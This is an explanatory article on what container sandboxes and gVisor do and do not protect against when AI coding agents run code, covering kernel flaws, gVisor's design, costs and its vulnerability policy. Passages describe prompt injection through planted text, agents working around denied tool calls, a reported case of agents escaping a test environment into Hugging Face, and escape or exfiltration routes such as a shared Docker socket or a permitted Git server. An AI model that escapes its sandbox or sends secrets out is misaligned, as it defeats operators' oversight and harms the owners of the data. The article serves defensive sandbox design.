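# What container sandboxes such as gVisor do and do not protect against in agent deployments

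## Agents, containers and the shared kernel

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running software that might do damage. Cloud companies have long used sandboxes to run strangers' code, and operators now run AI agents in them too. An agent here is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls services in a loop. Many agent sandboxes are containers, which are groups of processes with a restricted view of the system. Containers ordinarily share the host kernel, the core of the operating system on the physical or virtual machine where they run. gVisor is an open-source program that sits between a container and the host kernel, so that code in the container has fewer ways to exploit a kernel bug.

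An agent can also do harm without exploiting a kernel bug. It can delete files it is allowed to write, or send a secret to a service it is allowed to contact. How much a container sandbox helps depends on which of these dangers the operator faces.

Many people run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and a university's online forums, so the figure is only weak evidence of how common this is.

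### How an agent runs a command

A language model only produces text. Some of that text is a request, in a fixed format, to do something such as read a file or run a command. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. By then the model may have made hundreds of calls, and the main result is often the changed code on the user's machine.

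Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of two files, followed by an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. It ends by reporting the fix in one sentence. By default, Anthropic's software sets no limit on the number of rounds of requests.

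Execution is the step that matters for security. Once the harness starts a command, it runs as an ordinary program with whatever access its environment gives it. If the model asks for a test run, for example, the command executes the project's test code and every library the tests load, and the model may have read very little of that code. Harnesses can check a command before it starts. Anthropic's lets an operator approve some tools in advance, block others or require approval for everything. These checks apply only to the request, and the operating system controls what the program does afterwards. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

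### What a container isolates

A running program is a process. It can calculate in its own memory, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Each request to the kernel is a system call, which *syscalls(2)* in the Linux man-pages defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of C code behind them, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), an engineer's comparison of sandboxing methods. The kernel attack surface is all the kernel code that an untrusted program can cause to run, and so might exploit.

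Tools such as Docker build a container out of several kernel features, three of which do most of the work.

- Namespaces control what a process can see. A namespace wraps a shared resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, covering among other things process numbers, the file system, network devices and user identities. A process in a container therefore sees its own short list of processes and none of the host's.
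- Control groups limit how much a process can use. Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)* describes them as groups of processes whose consumption of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can limit and monitor. They keep one container from starving the rest of the machine. They do nothing to keep it away from another container's data, as Docker notes in its security guide.
- Seccomp filters system calls. The kernel compares each call with a list of rules and refuses those that the rules do not allow. The default list from Docker blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, a compromise that keeps most applications working.

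The weakness of this arrangement is that the host kernel enforces all three. Every system call that the filter allows still runs code in the host kernel, and a bug in that code can undo the namespaces and the other protections. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes the filter as a way to reduce the exposed kernel surface, for use with other mechanisms.

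A tighter system call filter reduces the risk of a kernel exploit. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on generating such filters automatically, explains that the more system calls a container may make, the larger the attack surface and the more likely an intruder is to find a kernel bug to exploit. It assumes the intruder already controls a program in the container. But a tight filter has to fit one particular program, because a configuration general enough for most programs has to expose most of the kernel, as gVisor's security introduction points out. Such a filter is harder to write for a coding agent, which may compile a program and then run an unfamiliar test suite, than for a web server, which makes much the same calls every day.

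Container isolation can fail without a kernel bug. In January 2024, a flaw was disclosed in runc, the standard program for starting containers. Runc left a file descriptor to the host's file system open when it handed over control to the container, and code in the container could use that descriptor to reach the host's files. According to shayon.dev, the mount namespace remained intact.

### One bug, every container on the machine

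An escape means running code or reading data on the host, outside the sandbox. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw made public on 29 April 2026, shows how a shared kernel makes escapes possible. The flaw had been in the kernel's cryptographic code since 2017 and let any program without special privileges become root, the account that may do anything on a Linux system. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026), it allowed a program to corrupt data that the kernel keeps in memory for the host and all its containers. One vulnerable kernel therefore put the entire machine at risk, however well its containers were separated.

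It took a few days to become clear how readily the flaw worked from inside a container. On 30 April, Stanescu (2026) wrote in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* that it might help an attacker escape, but that nobody had yet published an exploit that did so. A Red Hat engineer then tried to break out of one of the company's own containers. In the resulting post, *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), Red Hat calls the flaw exploitable and says default controls are probably insufficient. The post also promotes Red Hat's security products, which is a reason to discount its assessment somewhat. However, Docker has since changed its default filter to block the route to the faulty code, citing privilege escalation inside containers.

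The Linux developers had committed a fix on 1 April, but on the day of disclosure no distribution had shipped a kernel containing it, according to CERT-EU (2026), the security team of the EU institutions. CERT-EU advised giving priority to machines that run containers under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many computers, and to machines that automatically build and test code from untrusted sources. The second group does much the same work as a coding agent.

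Copy Fail was one of several such flaws. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu and the publisher of Stanescu's notice, issued notices on four more privilege-escalation flaws that emerged between May and July. In August, OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, warned its members that another flaw, SCTPhantom, might allow an escape from a container to the host. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported six further Linux flaws on 26 October, one of which had a working root exploit and no merged fix.

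Ordinary containers stop some attacks. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites an earlier study in which 56.82% of 88 common vulnerabilities could breach containers with default settings and the rest could not. But the survey also concludes that operators cannot patch every kernel flaw in systems that are in use, and that they need further layers of defence. gVisor's developers, who have a product to promote, say more starkly that a program behind the usual Linux restrictions is "only one system call away from host compromise". That is true only where an exploitable bug lies behind a call that the filter permits, a condition that was not hard to meet in 2026.

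### Where harmful actions come from

Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full control of the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility. That is a sensible rule for designing a sandbox, which has to contain the agent regardless of the cause. An operator deciding what to put inside the sandbox needs to know more about the causes, and three of them recur.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in a source file. This can work because, in the loop that Bolin describes, the harness appends the output of each tool call to the same prompt that carries the user's request. Codex labels parts of the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will do so. If the model follows the planted instructions, its next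 tool call serves the attacker, who never needed access to the machine.

Malicious software is another source of risk. Coding agents install packages, bundles of code published by other people, and a package's code runs with the agent's access. Prasakis mentions a variant peculiar to language models, in which the model makes up a plausible package name and malware exists under that name. A model can also pick a real, popular package that an attacker has taken over, which does the same damage even though the choice was reasonable.

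The remaining source is the model itself, which may pursue its task in ways nobody intended, even without an attacker. Anthropic's description of its agent loop includes a mild example. When the harness denies a tool call, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Users usually want this persistence, but not when the obstacle is a security control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Prasakis cites the case as a sign of how hard it is to sandbox powerful agents.

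Any of these can lead to an attack on the kernel, but an agent with a valid password and an open connection can also do a great deal of harm without attacking the kernel, by using system calls that work as intended.

### A running example

Consider an invented case. A company has a repository, a project folder with its full history of changes, in which one test fails. It assigns a coding agent to repair the test. The agent works in a container and has the following access:

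- It can read and write every file in the repository.
- It holds a Git token, a secret that identifies it to the server where the company keeps its code. The token opens 40 repositories, including the one with the failing test.
- Its home folder contains a cloud key, a secret that opens the company's account with a cloud provider.
- Its egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, may go to three destinations: a package proxy, which supplies software packages; the Git server; and a model API, through which the harness queries the model.

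These three destinations form an allowlist of permitted services, the only places the sandbox may contact. The agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through those services.

### Which boundary to strengthen

People who design protections for agents disagree about where the main boundary should be. Some favour a user-space kernel such as gVisor, a program that handles the container's system calls itself, outside the host kernel. Others favour a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. Both put a layer between the agent's code and the host kernel. A third group gives priority to limiting which files the agent can write, which secrets it holds and which services it can use.

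Prasakis calls the boundary between the sandbox and its host "south" and the boundary between the sandbox and every other machine "north". Strengthening one does little to strengthen the other. gVisor's developers acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox keeps all the access that the operator gave the sandbox. According to shayon.dev, isolation from the kernel is "only half the problem", because code that cannot escape can still send out every secret it can read if its network access is unrestricted.

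So the disagreement is about whether to first strengthen the boundary around the kernel or the one around everything the agent may use.

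## The case for a user-space kernel: how gVisor works

The argument for strengthening the kernel boundary first is based on how escapes tend to happen. gVisor's *Security Model* describes bugs that attackers reach through system calls as "the most common form of exploit", though it gives no figures. Copy Fail is one example. Every program can make system calls, and an attacker can choose their arguments, order and timing to trigger a mistake in the kernel code that handles them. Most kernels are written in C, where memory errors are easy to make.

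If they are right, the safest course is to keep untrusted code from using the host kernel directly. Inspecting each call and then passing it to the host kernel does not achieve that. A call that passes inspection can still trigger a bug, and in a program with several threads, one thread can change a call's arguments after the check. In *gVisor*, Google vice-president Brewer describes a similar weakness in work he began at Berkeley in 1996, which intercepted system calls to improve Linux security. Like a later system named Dune, it forwarded the calls to the normal Linux kernel, so attackers could still reach the kernel.

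gVisor carries out the calls itself. Its main process, the Sentry, contains a fresh implementation of Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems, networking and process management. To the program in the sandbox, the Sentry is the kernel. To the host, it is an ordinary process. gVisor's security introduction gives the example of a program that requests its own process number. The Sentry looks up the number in its own table and returns it without making any host call. Some requests do need the host. When one program in the sandbox waits for data from another, for instance, the Sentry may make a host call to pause until the data arrives. But it makes that call for its own purposes and with its own arguments, and it never passes a program's call straight through.

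This design also avoids the difficulty of writing a tight system call filter for a coding agent. The filter around gVisor only has to fit the Sentry, which is the same program whatever the agent does.

### How gVisor intercepts system calls

gVisor has to stop each call before the host kernel acts on it. Its developers use the word platform for the mechanism that does this, and they currently support two, Systrap and KVM.

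Systrap, the default platform, relies on seccomp, the kernel's system call filter, which can allow, refuse or trap a call. gVisor's *The systrap platform* explains that when a call is trapped, the kernel sends a signal to the thread that made it. A small piece of gVisor code receives the signal and hands control to the Sentry, which handles the call and returns a result. The host kernel therefore still runs a little code for each trapped call, to check the filter and deliver the signal, but it does not run the function that the program requested.

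The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features through the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The Sentry acts as both the guest operating system and the program that manages the virtual machine, but there is no virtual hardware, and the sandbox still behaves like a group of processes. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines, where it is fastest, and Systrap inside virtual machines or where those features are unavailable. KVM can run inside another virtual machine, but gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against this in production because it is slow and has a history of security problems.

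Older descriptions of gVisor often mention the ptrace platform, which used Linux's debugging interface. Systrap replaced it as the default in mid-2023. The ptrace code remains in the project, but the developers no longer support it and expect to remove it.

### Reading a file from the repository

In the hypothetical case of the failing test, the agent's test run has to read a source file in the repository, which is on the host and which the operator has made available to the container. In gVisor, the read involves the test program, the Sentry, a helper process called the Gofer, and the host kernel. The steps below apply when the directfs option is off.

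1. The test program makes a system call to open the file. The platform intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry works out that the file is on the host. It cannot see the host's file system, so it sends a request to the Gofer over a socket that connects the two processes.
3. The Gofer, which runs with slightly more privilege, opens the file through the host kernel. It then passes the Sentry a file descriptor, a handle to a file that is already open. The Gofer can reach only the folders that the container's configuration lists.
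4. The test program makes a second system call, to read from the file. The platform intercepts this one too. The Sentry makes its own read call on the descriptor it received and copies the contents into the test program's memory.

The host kernel still reads the file, but the Sentry and the Gofer compose every request it receives, so a malicious program cannot pass the kernel a strange path or an unusual combination of flags.

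Since 2023, however, directfs has been on by default. It lets the Sentry open the container's files without going through the Gofer. Operators can turn it off, or choose an even stricter configuration in which the Gofer also performs the reads and writes and the Sentry has no access to the file system.

Separating the two processes limits the damage if an attacker takes over one of them. gVisor (2019) describes the original design, in which the Gofer could use files but not the host's network, and the Sentry could use the network but not open files. Directfs weakens that separation.

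Writes take the same route as reads, so none of this affects which files the agent may change.

### Connecting to the package proxy

Suppose the test also needs a missing library, and the agent runs an installer that contacts the package proxy. In an ordinary container, the installer's calls to create a socket and open a connection run in the host kernel's networking code, which exposes that code to the installer. *gVisor Networking Security* (Gudger, 2020) put the networking code at about 1.1 million lines, several times the size of the whole gVisor project at the time, and counted over 150 options for the most common types of socket.

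gVisor has its own network stack, Netstack, which runs inside the Sentry. When the installer asks for a socket, Netstack creates one that exists only in the sandbox. It opens the connection and divides the installer's data into packets. The Sentry then writes the packets to a virtual network device, and the host forwards them towards the proxy much as it would forward packets from another machine. Replies come back the same way. Gudger explains that the Sentry needs at most three kinds of host call for all of this.

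The host kernel still processes the packets, and a bug in its packet-handling code could matter. Gudger argues that this code routinely handles traffic from the open internet and so has had a lot of scrutiny. The installer also controls only the contents of its packets, since Netstack writes the addresses and other headers. An operator can switch to the host's own network stack for speed, but this gives the Sentry access to 15 more system calls.

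The operator's network rules for the container, rather than gVisor, determine whether a packet may reach the proxy.

### The second barrier

A program that cannot attack the host kernel directly can still attack the Sentry, which is large and complicated. gVisor's developers try to make such attacks difficult, and they also plan for the possibility that one succeeds.

The developers' main precaution was to write the Sentry in Go, which checks that a program stays within the bounds of its data and manages most memory automatically. This rules out many of the errors that lead to exploits in C. Go lets programmers bypass these checks with operations that it labels unsafe, and the Sentry needs some of them. gVisor confines unsafe code to files whose names end in "unsafe.go", so that reviewers can find it. The Sentry may not include any C code, and its core generally may not use outside libraries.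 The developers also fuzz the Sentry continuously, feeding it unusual inputs to find bugs.

The plan for a successful attack is to put the Sentry in a sandbox of its own. Voznika (2020), in *Containing a Real Vulnerability*, describes the parts:

- A control group limits the memory and processor time that the Sentry can use.
- Empty namespaces hide the host's files and users from it.
- Its root folder is read-only and contains nothing except a standard directory of process information.
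- It runs as a user with no special privileges.
- A seccomp filter blocks most system calls and checks the arguments of those it allows. In the 2020 setup that Voznika describes, the Sentry could not start a program on the host, open a file or create a socket. Directfs, now the default, lets it open files.

An attacker who takes over the Sentry can run code in a process on the host, but that process can do very little. Voznika argues that a compromised Sentry is more restricted than an ordinary, uncompromised container. To escape, the attacker also needs a bug in the host kernel that is reachable through one of the few system calls the filter allows. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so one bug is unlikely to work against both.

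A compromised Sentry is still useful to an attacker. Voznika worried most about its connection to the network device, through which an attacker could bypass Netstack, which normally writes the packet headers, and send packets of any form. The attacker would also control everything else in the same sandbox. Under Kubernetes, one Sentry serves a whole pod, a group of containers that run together, so an exploit could break the separation between two agents in the same pod.

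A flaw published on 9 October 2026 allowed this kind of compromise. According to stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects vulnerability records, a program with ordinary container privileges could use it to run its own code in the Sentry on every platform. Seccomp and namespaces still confined the Sentry, according to the same record, so the flaw alone did not allow an escape. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In 2019 gVisor's developers had listed this among the kinds of bug that Go eliminates. Go does prevent it in memory that Go manages, but this error was in the memory that the Sentry itself manages and provides to sandboxed programs.

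A more serious flaw, published two weeks earlier, was in the Gofer. It let an attacker run code as root on the host without first taking over the Sentry. According to stack.watch, the host had to have a particular device feature enabled, and the attacker had to be able to supply the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. An agent working in an image its operator built would not meet the second condition, but a hosting service that accepts images from its customers might. The claim that an attacker needs two exploits therefore holds for attacks through the Sentry, but not always for attacks through the Gofer.

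### How many system calls remain

gVisor's developers usually measure its benefit by comparing the number of system calls it implements for the programs inside with the number the Sentry can make to the host. In 2019 gVisor implemented 237 of about 350 Linux calls, and the Sentry could make 53 host calls without networking and 68 with it. People still cite these figures, but both counts have since grown.

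gVisor generates a table of the system calls it supports from its source code. In March 2026, the table for Intel and AMD processors listed full or partial support for 274 of 350 calls. The ARM table listed 250 of 294 in July. Some of the partial entries are stubs, which accept a call and do almost nothing.

The best recent figures on host system calls come from *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which tested five sandbox products on the same server in May. The Sentry's filter allowed 84 host system calls. The Sentry used 33 of them when the sandbox repeatedly printed a line of text, and 41 when it repeatedly loaded two large Python libraries. An ordinary container in the product Daytona used 57 and 62 on the same tasks and had no system call filter by default.

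The figure of 84 holds for one configuration. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) explains that gVisor builds the filter each time the Sentry starts, and that the list of allowed calls depends on the platform and on features such as GPU access.

The number of calls is also a crude measure of risk, because some calls lead to far more kernel code than others. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore also checked 14 kernel features that had figured in past exploits. Code in the gVisor sandbox could reach 5 of them, compared with 11 for code in the Daytona container. They stress that an attacker who can reach a feature cannot necessarily exploit it. gVisor does better partly because the Sentry does not implement several of the more powerful and bug-prone parts of Linux, so legitimate programs in the sandbox cannot use them either.

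gVisor reduces the variety of host calls, but not necessarily their number. In the Python test, the Sentry made about 1.3 million host calls and the ordinary container about 0.9 million. A single call from a program can lead to several by the Sentry, mostly to coordinate its own threads.

### A kernel flaw from 2020

gVisor's developers like to illustrate the design with CVE-2020-14386, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. A researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks found it while auditing a new kernel release. It allowed a program in a container to corrupt the host kernel's memory and become root. To exploit it, the program needed permission to create raw sockets, which let a program build its own network packets. Docker gives containers that permission by default because diagnostic tools such as ping rely on it.

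gVisor users were not exposed, for several reasons. gVisor disables raw sockets unless the administrator turns them on. Even with raw sockets on, the flaw was in a Linux feature for fast packet handling that gVisor had never implemented. And the sandbox's network calls went to Netstack, which contains none of the faulty code. Voznika adds that if Netstack had contained a similar mistake, Go's checks would probably have caught it, and that the restrictions on the Sentry would have prevented an escape in any case.

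Brewer reports that the flaw did not affect customers of Google's Cloud Run, Cloud Functions and standard App Engine services, which all run on gVisor, and that these customers did not have to install anything. Customers who ran gVisor on their own Kubernetes machines were also protected, but Brewer still advised them to upgrade because some system containers on those machines ran outside gVisor.

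Both accounts come from Google, which created gVisor and sells services based on it. The facts are not in dispute, but they support only part of the design. The attack failed because it could not reach the vulnerable code. It did not involve taking over a Sentry, so it did not test the sandbox around the Sentry.

### What gVisor costs in speed

Each intercepted system call takes longer than a normal one, so how much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes them. The anonymous, undated blog post *a tour of the gvisor front* compares the same tasks in an ordinary container and under gVisor with Systrap.

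| Task | Time or cost relative to an ordinary container |
|---|---|
| Computing a checksum of a 256-megabyte file | 1.4 times |
| Starting a container | 4.1 times |
| Serving web pages | 5.8 times |
| Exchanging tiny messages with a database, using the host's network stack | 10.6 times |
| Exchanging tiny messages with a database, using Netstack | 12.4 times |

These are one person's measurements, but the pattern agrees with Brewer's remark that the overhead grows more with the number of calls than with the amount of data. The last two rows also suggest that most of the networking overhead comes from handling the calls, and relatively little from Netstack.

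Building software is closer to what a coding agent does. Perot timed a build of a C++ library and found that removing the filter around the Sentry would save at most 3.4 seconds, about 3.6% of the total time and 15% of the overhead that gVisor added. These figures imply that gVisor made the build roughly a third slower. Perot's team later shortened the filter to less than a quarter of its former length.

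In the blog's test, starting a container took about half a second with gVisor and 0.12 seconds without it. Operators can avoid some of this delay by saving a running sandbox and restoring copies of it. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported restoring a sandbox with two gigabytes of memory in 0.94 seconds from a slow disk, or 0.07 seconds if the host already had the data in memory.

### What gVisor costs in compatibility

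A program in the sandbox can use only the Linux features that gVisor's developers have implemented. gVisor's *Applications* says there "are (and always will be) unimplemented features and bugs". Many of the 76 missing calls are obsolete or are for tasks that no container should perform, such as loading kernel modules. Others matter to some users. For example, several standard tools for tracing performance problems do not run under gVisor. The gaps are shrinking, and in September 2026 the developers added support for systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems.

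Tencent has published by far the largest test of compatibility. The Chinese technology company uses gVisor to train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 test cases from ten collections of programming tasks. They traced problems in about 1.7% of the cases to gVisor and fixed most of those problems. The table gives the share of cases that passed overall and in three of the collections.

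| Collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

Overall, gVisor ended up slightly ahead of ordinary containers, presumably by chance, since some of the tests pass or fail at random. It still trailed by almost one percentage point in Multi-SWE-RL, and two cases still failed in terminal-bench2. But the original problems were concentrated in a few projects, and a single fix often repaired hundreds of cases.

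Some faults were subtle. In one, gVisor changed a value that Linux leaves alone, which made a common terminal program keep a processor core 96.6% busy while doing nothing. In another, gVisor lacked a system call for copying data between files, so 16 of one project's tests failed.

Other failures only appeared to be caused by gVisor. One Android project often failed to build under gVisor, but Tan and colleagues found that it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. Two build steps were interfering with each other, and gVisor's slower calls made this more likely. An agent cannot easily tell such failures from those that gVisor causes. If the test in the invented repository fails only because of the sandbox, the agent may try to fix code that was never broken. Tan and colleagues recommend first checking whether a suspicious failure also occurs in an ordinary container.

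The article appeared on gVisor's own blog and reports only whether tests pass, not how long they take or how well the sandbox withstands attack. It is still good evidence that gVisor can run most of what a coding agent needs.

### Who runs agent code on gVisor

Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this training. Tan and colleagues say the company chose gVisor partly for its smaller kernel attack surface. It also works with Docker and Kubernetes, which Tencent already used, and can run inside ordinary rented virtual machines, which makes it cheaper than microVMs that need physical servers. The researchers also found gVisor easier to use with graphics processors.

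gVisor's public list of users, as it stood in November 2026, includes two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic uses gVisor to contain the code that its model runs in claude.ai, and OpenAI uses it for "some higher-risk tasks" such as code execution. Google, which runs millions of instances a day, uses it for several of its cloud services. Modal, which rents out computing power to AI developers, runs its customers' jobs on it, and Snowflake uses it for customers' Python code. Smaller companies on the list, such as Beam and Tines, sell sandboxes or automation tools for agents. Companies can add themselves to the list, and a few of them, including Tailscale, use only Netstack and not the sandbox.

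Most of these companies run model-written code in gVisor, but the harness can run there too. In an April 2026 demonstration, gVisor (2026) ran three agents in separate sandboxes, with further sandboxes for the models and the agents' chat server. The developers said the setup had no practical use, but it showed that gVisor could run all the parts. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, recommends gVisor for isolating untrusted code in its guide *gVisor Isolation*.

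Some of these users combine gVisor with other protections. Deductive AI, whose agents investigate faults in companies' software, runs agent-written code in disposable gVisor sandboxes and uses a separate system to isolate those sandboxes on the network.

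## What gVisor's own security policy covers and leaves out

gVisor's developers publish a policy on which bugs they treat as vulnerabilities in gVisor. Security researchers use the policy, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, to decide what to report and to whom. It also works as a precise statement of what gVisor should prevent, because it goes through individual cases and gives a verdict on each.

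The developers generally assign a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, only to a bug that meets three conditions:

- The harm crosses the boundary of the sandbox.
- The attacker did not control the sandbox's configuration at the start.
- The problem is specific to gVisor and would not occur in another kind of sandbox. Anyone who reports a bug has to explain what happens when the same attack runs in an ordinary container.

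gVisor's developers added a classification of bugs to the security policy in January 2024 and revised the policy file three times between February and April 2026, according to the change log for that file, *SECURITY.md*. In May 2024, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* classified bugs only by the harm they did. The current version also classifies them by what the attacker already controlled, and it adds a category for sending data out of the sandbox.

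Google employees have so far had the final say over such rules. *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026) reports that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, accepted gVisor in September. It also describes a plan for voting by organisation, under which Google could no longer decide alone.

### How the policy classifies a bug

The policy places each bug on two scales. One is the kind of harm, which can be summarised in six groups:

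- **Escape:** the attacker runs code on the host. Taking over the Sentry does not count by itself.
- **Host data access:** the attacker reads host files, or details about them, that the sandbox should not see.
- **Exfiltration:** the attacker sends data out of the sandbox in a way that its configuration should have prevented.
- **Movement between sandboxes:** the attacker gets into another sandbox on the same host.
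- **Denial of service:** the attacker crashes or disables the host or another sandbox.
- **Harm inside one sandbox:** the attacker becomes root there, reads what root can read, crashes the sandbox or corrupts its data.

The other scale ranks what the attacker controls at the start. It has seven levels: traffic coming into the sandbox, an ordinary process in it, root in it, the container image, the sandbox's configuration, gVisor's own settings on that machine, and root on the host. The higher levels include the lower ones. For example, someone who controls the image also has root in the sandbox, because they can replace any program in the image.

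A coding agent normally starts with an ordinary process or root in the sandbox, and the policy covers both. But some operators may let an agent build images or define new containers. If an agent can write a container's configuration, gVisor's developers generally don't regard an escape as a gVisor bug.

The table shows ten of the cases in the policy.

| Attacker starts with | Attacker's achievement | gVisor vulnerability? | Reason |
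|---|---|---|---|
| Root in the sandbox | Runs code on the host | Yes | Preventing this is gVisor's main purpose |
| Root in the sandbox | Writes to a host folder that nobody shared | Yes | The configuration gave no such access |
| Root in the sandbox | Crashes another sandbox | Yes | The harm crosses the boundary |
| Incoming traffic | Crashes a sandbox with malformed packets | Yes | The attacker had no access to the sandbox |
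| An ordinary process | Uses too much memory and crashes its own sandbox | No | The harm stays inside |
| An ordinary process | Writes to a file reserved for the sandbox's root | No | The harm stays inside |
| The configuration | Shares a host folder with the sandbox and reads it | No | Sharing is meant to work this way |
| A container-management socket | Starts containers outside gVisor | No | An ordinary container would allow it too |
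| gVisor's settings | Turns on host networking, then exploits a Linux bug | No | The bug is in Linux |
| Root on the host | Replaces gVisor with another runtime | No | The attacker already controls the host |

The developers have not assigned CVE numbers strictly by these rules. The site stack.watch lists nine for gVisor since 2018. They include the Sentry flaw of October 2026, which did not get past the restrictions around the Sentry, and a flaw published in May 2024 that only let root in a sandbox crash that same sandbox. Researchers can ask Google for a number even when the policy doesn't provide for one. The count is a poor guide to how often gVisor's boundary has failed, because it can include bugs that never reached the host and leaves out every escape that someone's configuration made possible.

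### How a configuration can give the host away

gVisor's introduction to its security explains that the Sentry asks the host for information only if the configuration of the sandboxed program allows that access. This is a useful safeguard, but the Sentry has no way of knowing whether the configuration was wise.

The simplest mistake is to share too much of the host's file system. An operator mounts a host folder (makes it available in the container) so that the agent can work on its files. In the invented case of the failing test, the agent needs the repository. If the operator mounts a developer's entire home folder instead, the agent can also read any passwords and keys stored there. gVisor handles those reads correctly, and its developers call the result intended behaviour. gVisor also hasn't failed if the agent deletes the repository that the operator gave it permission to change.

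Sharing a container-management socket with an agent gives it far more access than sharing a folder does. Docker, for example, has a background program on the host that creates containers, and other programs give it instructions through a special file called a socket. An operator might share this socket because a project's tests need to start a database in a container. The agent can then ask Docker for a new container that doesn't use gVisor and has access to the host's files. gVisor doesn't have to malfunction for this to happen, because the request goes through a channel the operator opened and a program outside the sandbox carries it out. gVisor's developers reject such cases because secure deployments do not expose the socket and because the same trick works from an ordinary container.

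Host networking weakens gVisor without opening an obvious way out. According to the gVisor security model, this setting replaces Netstack with the host kernel's network code and lets the Sentry create sockets on the host. A bug in Linux's network code that was previously out of reach may then be exploitable. The developers expect the setting to enlarge the attack surface, so they count an escape by this route as a Linux vulnerability. For an agent that runs unfamiliar code, the increase in speed is a small gain for the added risk.

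Privilege escalation inside one sandbox is different, because gVisor may be at fault. Suppose an operator runs the harness and the project's tests in the same sandbox, under separate user accounts so that the tests cannot read the harness's key for the model API. A bug in the Sentry might let the tests become root and read the key. Under the policy, this would not normally get a CVE number, because nothing crossed the sandbox boundary. The same applies to two agents in one Kubernetes pod, which share a Sentry. An operator who needs a dependable barrier between two programs should put them in separate sandboxes, because the developers do treat a breach between them as a vulnerability.

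### When a data leak counts

Exfiltration is the category that matters most for agents that hold secrets. A leak is a gVisor vulnerability only if the sandbox's configuration should have prevented it, so writing to a shared folder does not count. The policy's two examples of such vulnerabilities are writing to a host folder that the operator never shared and opening an outside connection when the sandbox's networking is off.

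In the invented case, networking is on because the agent needs its three permitted services. If the agent puts the cloud key into a file and uploads it to the Git server, it uses a connection the operator permitted, so gVisor's developers would not regard this as a flaw. They would probably take the same view if a mistake in the allowlist let the agent reach a fourth destination, since network rules outside gVisor enforce that list.

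If the operator turns off networking and shares only harmless folders, gVisor's security policy covers nearly every direct way of getting data out. Few coding agents can work under those restrictions, and each service the operator adds creates a path for data that gVisor is not designed to control.

### What gVisor leaves to the host

gVisor's developers assign three further problems to the host or the operator: hardware side channels, resource exhaustion and network policy.

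A hardware side channel lets one program work out another's secrets from traces in shared hardware, such as small differences in how long a memory access takes. The attacking program may not need any system calls, so intercepting them doesn't help much. gVisor's developers say there is "little defense that gVisor can provide" against hardware attacks. They advise operators to keep the host kernel and processor firmware up to date, and note that many of the host's own countermeasures still work when a program runs in a sandbox.

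The host can also control which programs share a processor core. Many processors run two threads on one core at the same time, which makes some side channels easier to exploit. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, offers gVisor through GKE Sandbox. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, gVisor reduces the risk there by using core scheduling, a Linux feature that keeps programs that do not trust each other from running on the same core at once. Google also turns off the second thread by default on most machines with Intel processors. Customers can turn it back on, and they pay for the same number of virtual processors either way.

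Resource exhaustion is more likely to happen by accident. An agent may start a test that never ends or that fills the machine's memory. gVisor relies on the host's control groups to limit resource use, and code in the sandbox cannot change those limits. The operator has to set them, and Google Cloud recommends doing so for every container in a sandbox. If one sandbox starves the others of processor time because the operator set no limit, that does not count as a denial-of-service vulnerability under the policy. The policy does cover bugs that let sandboxed code crash the host kernel.

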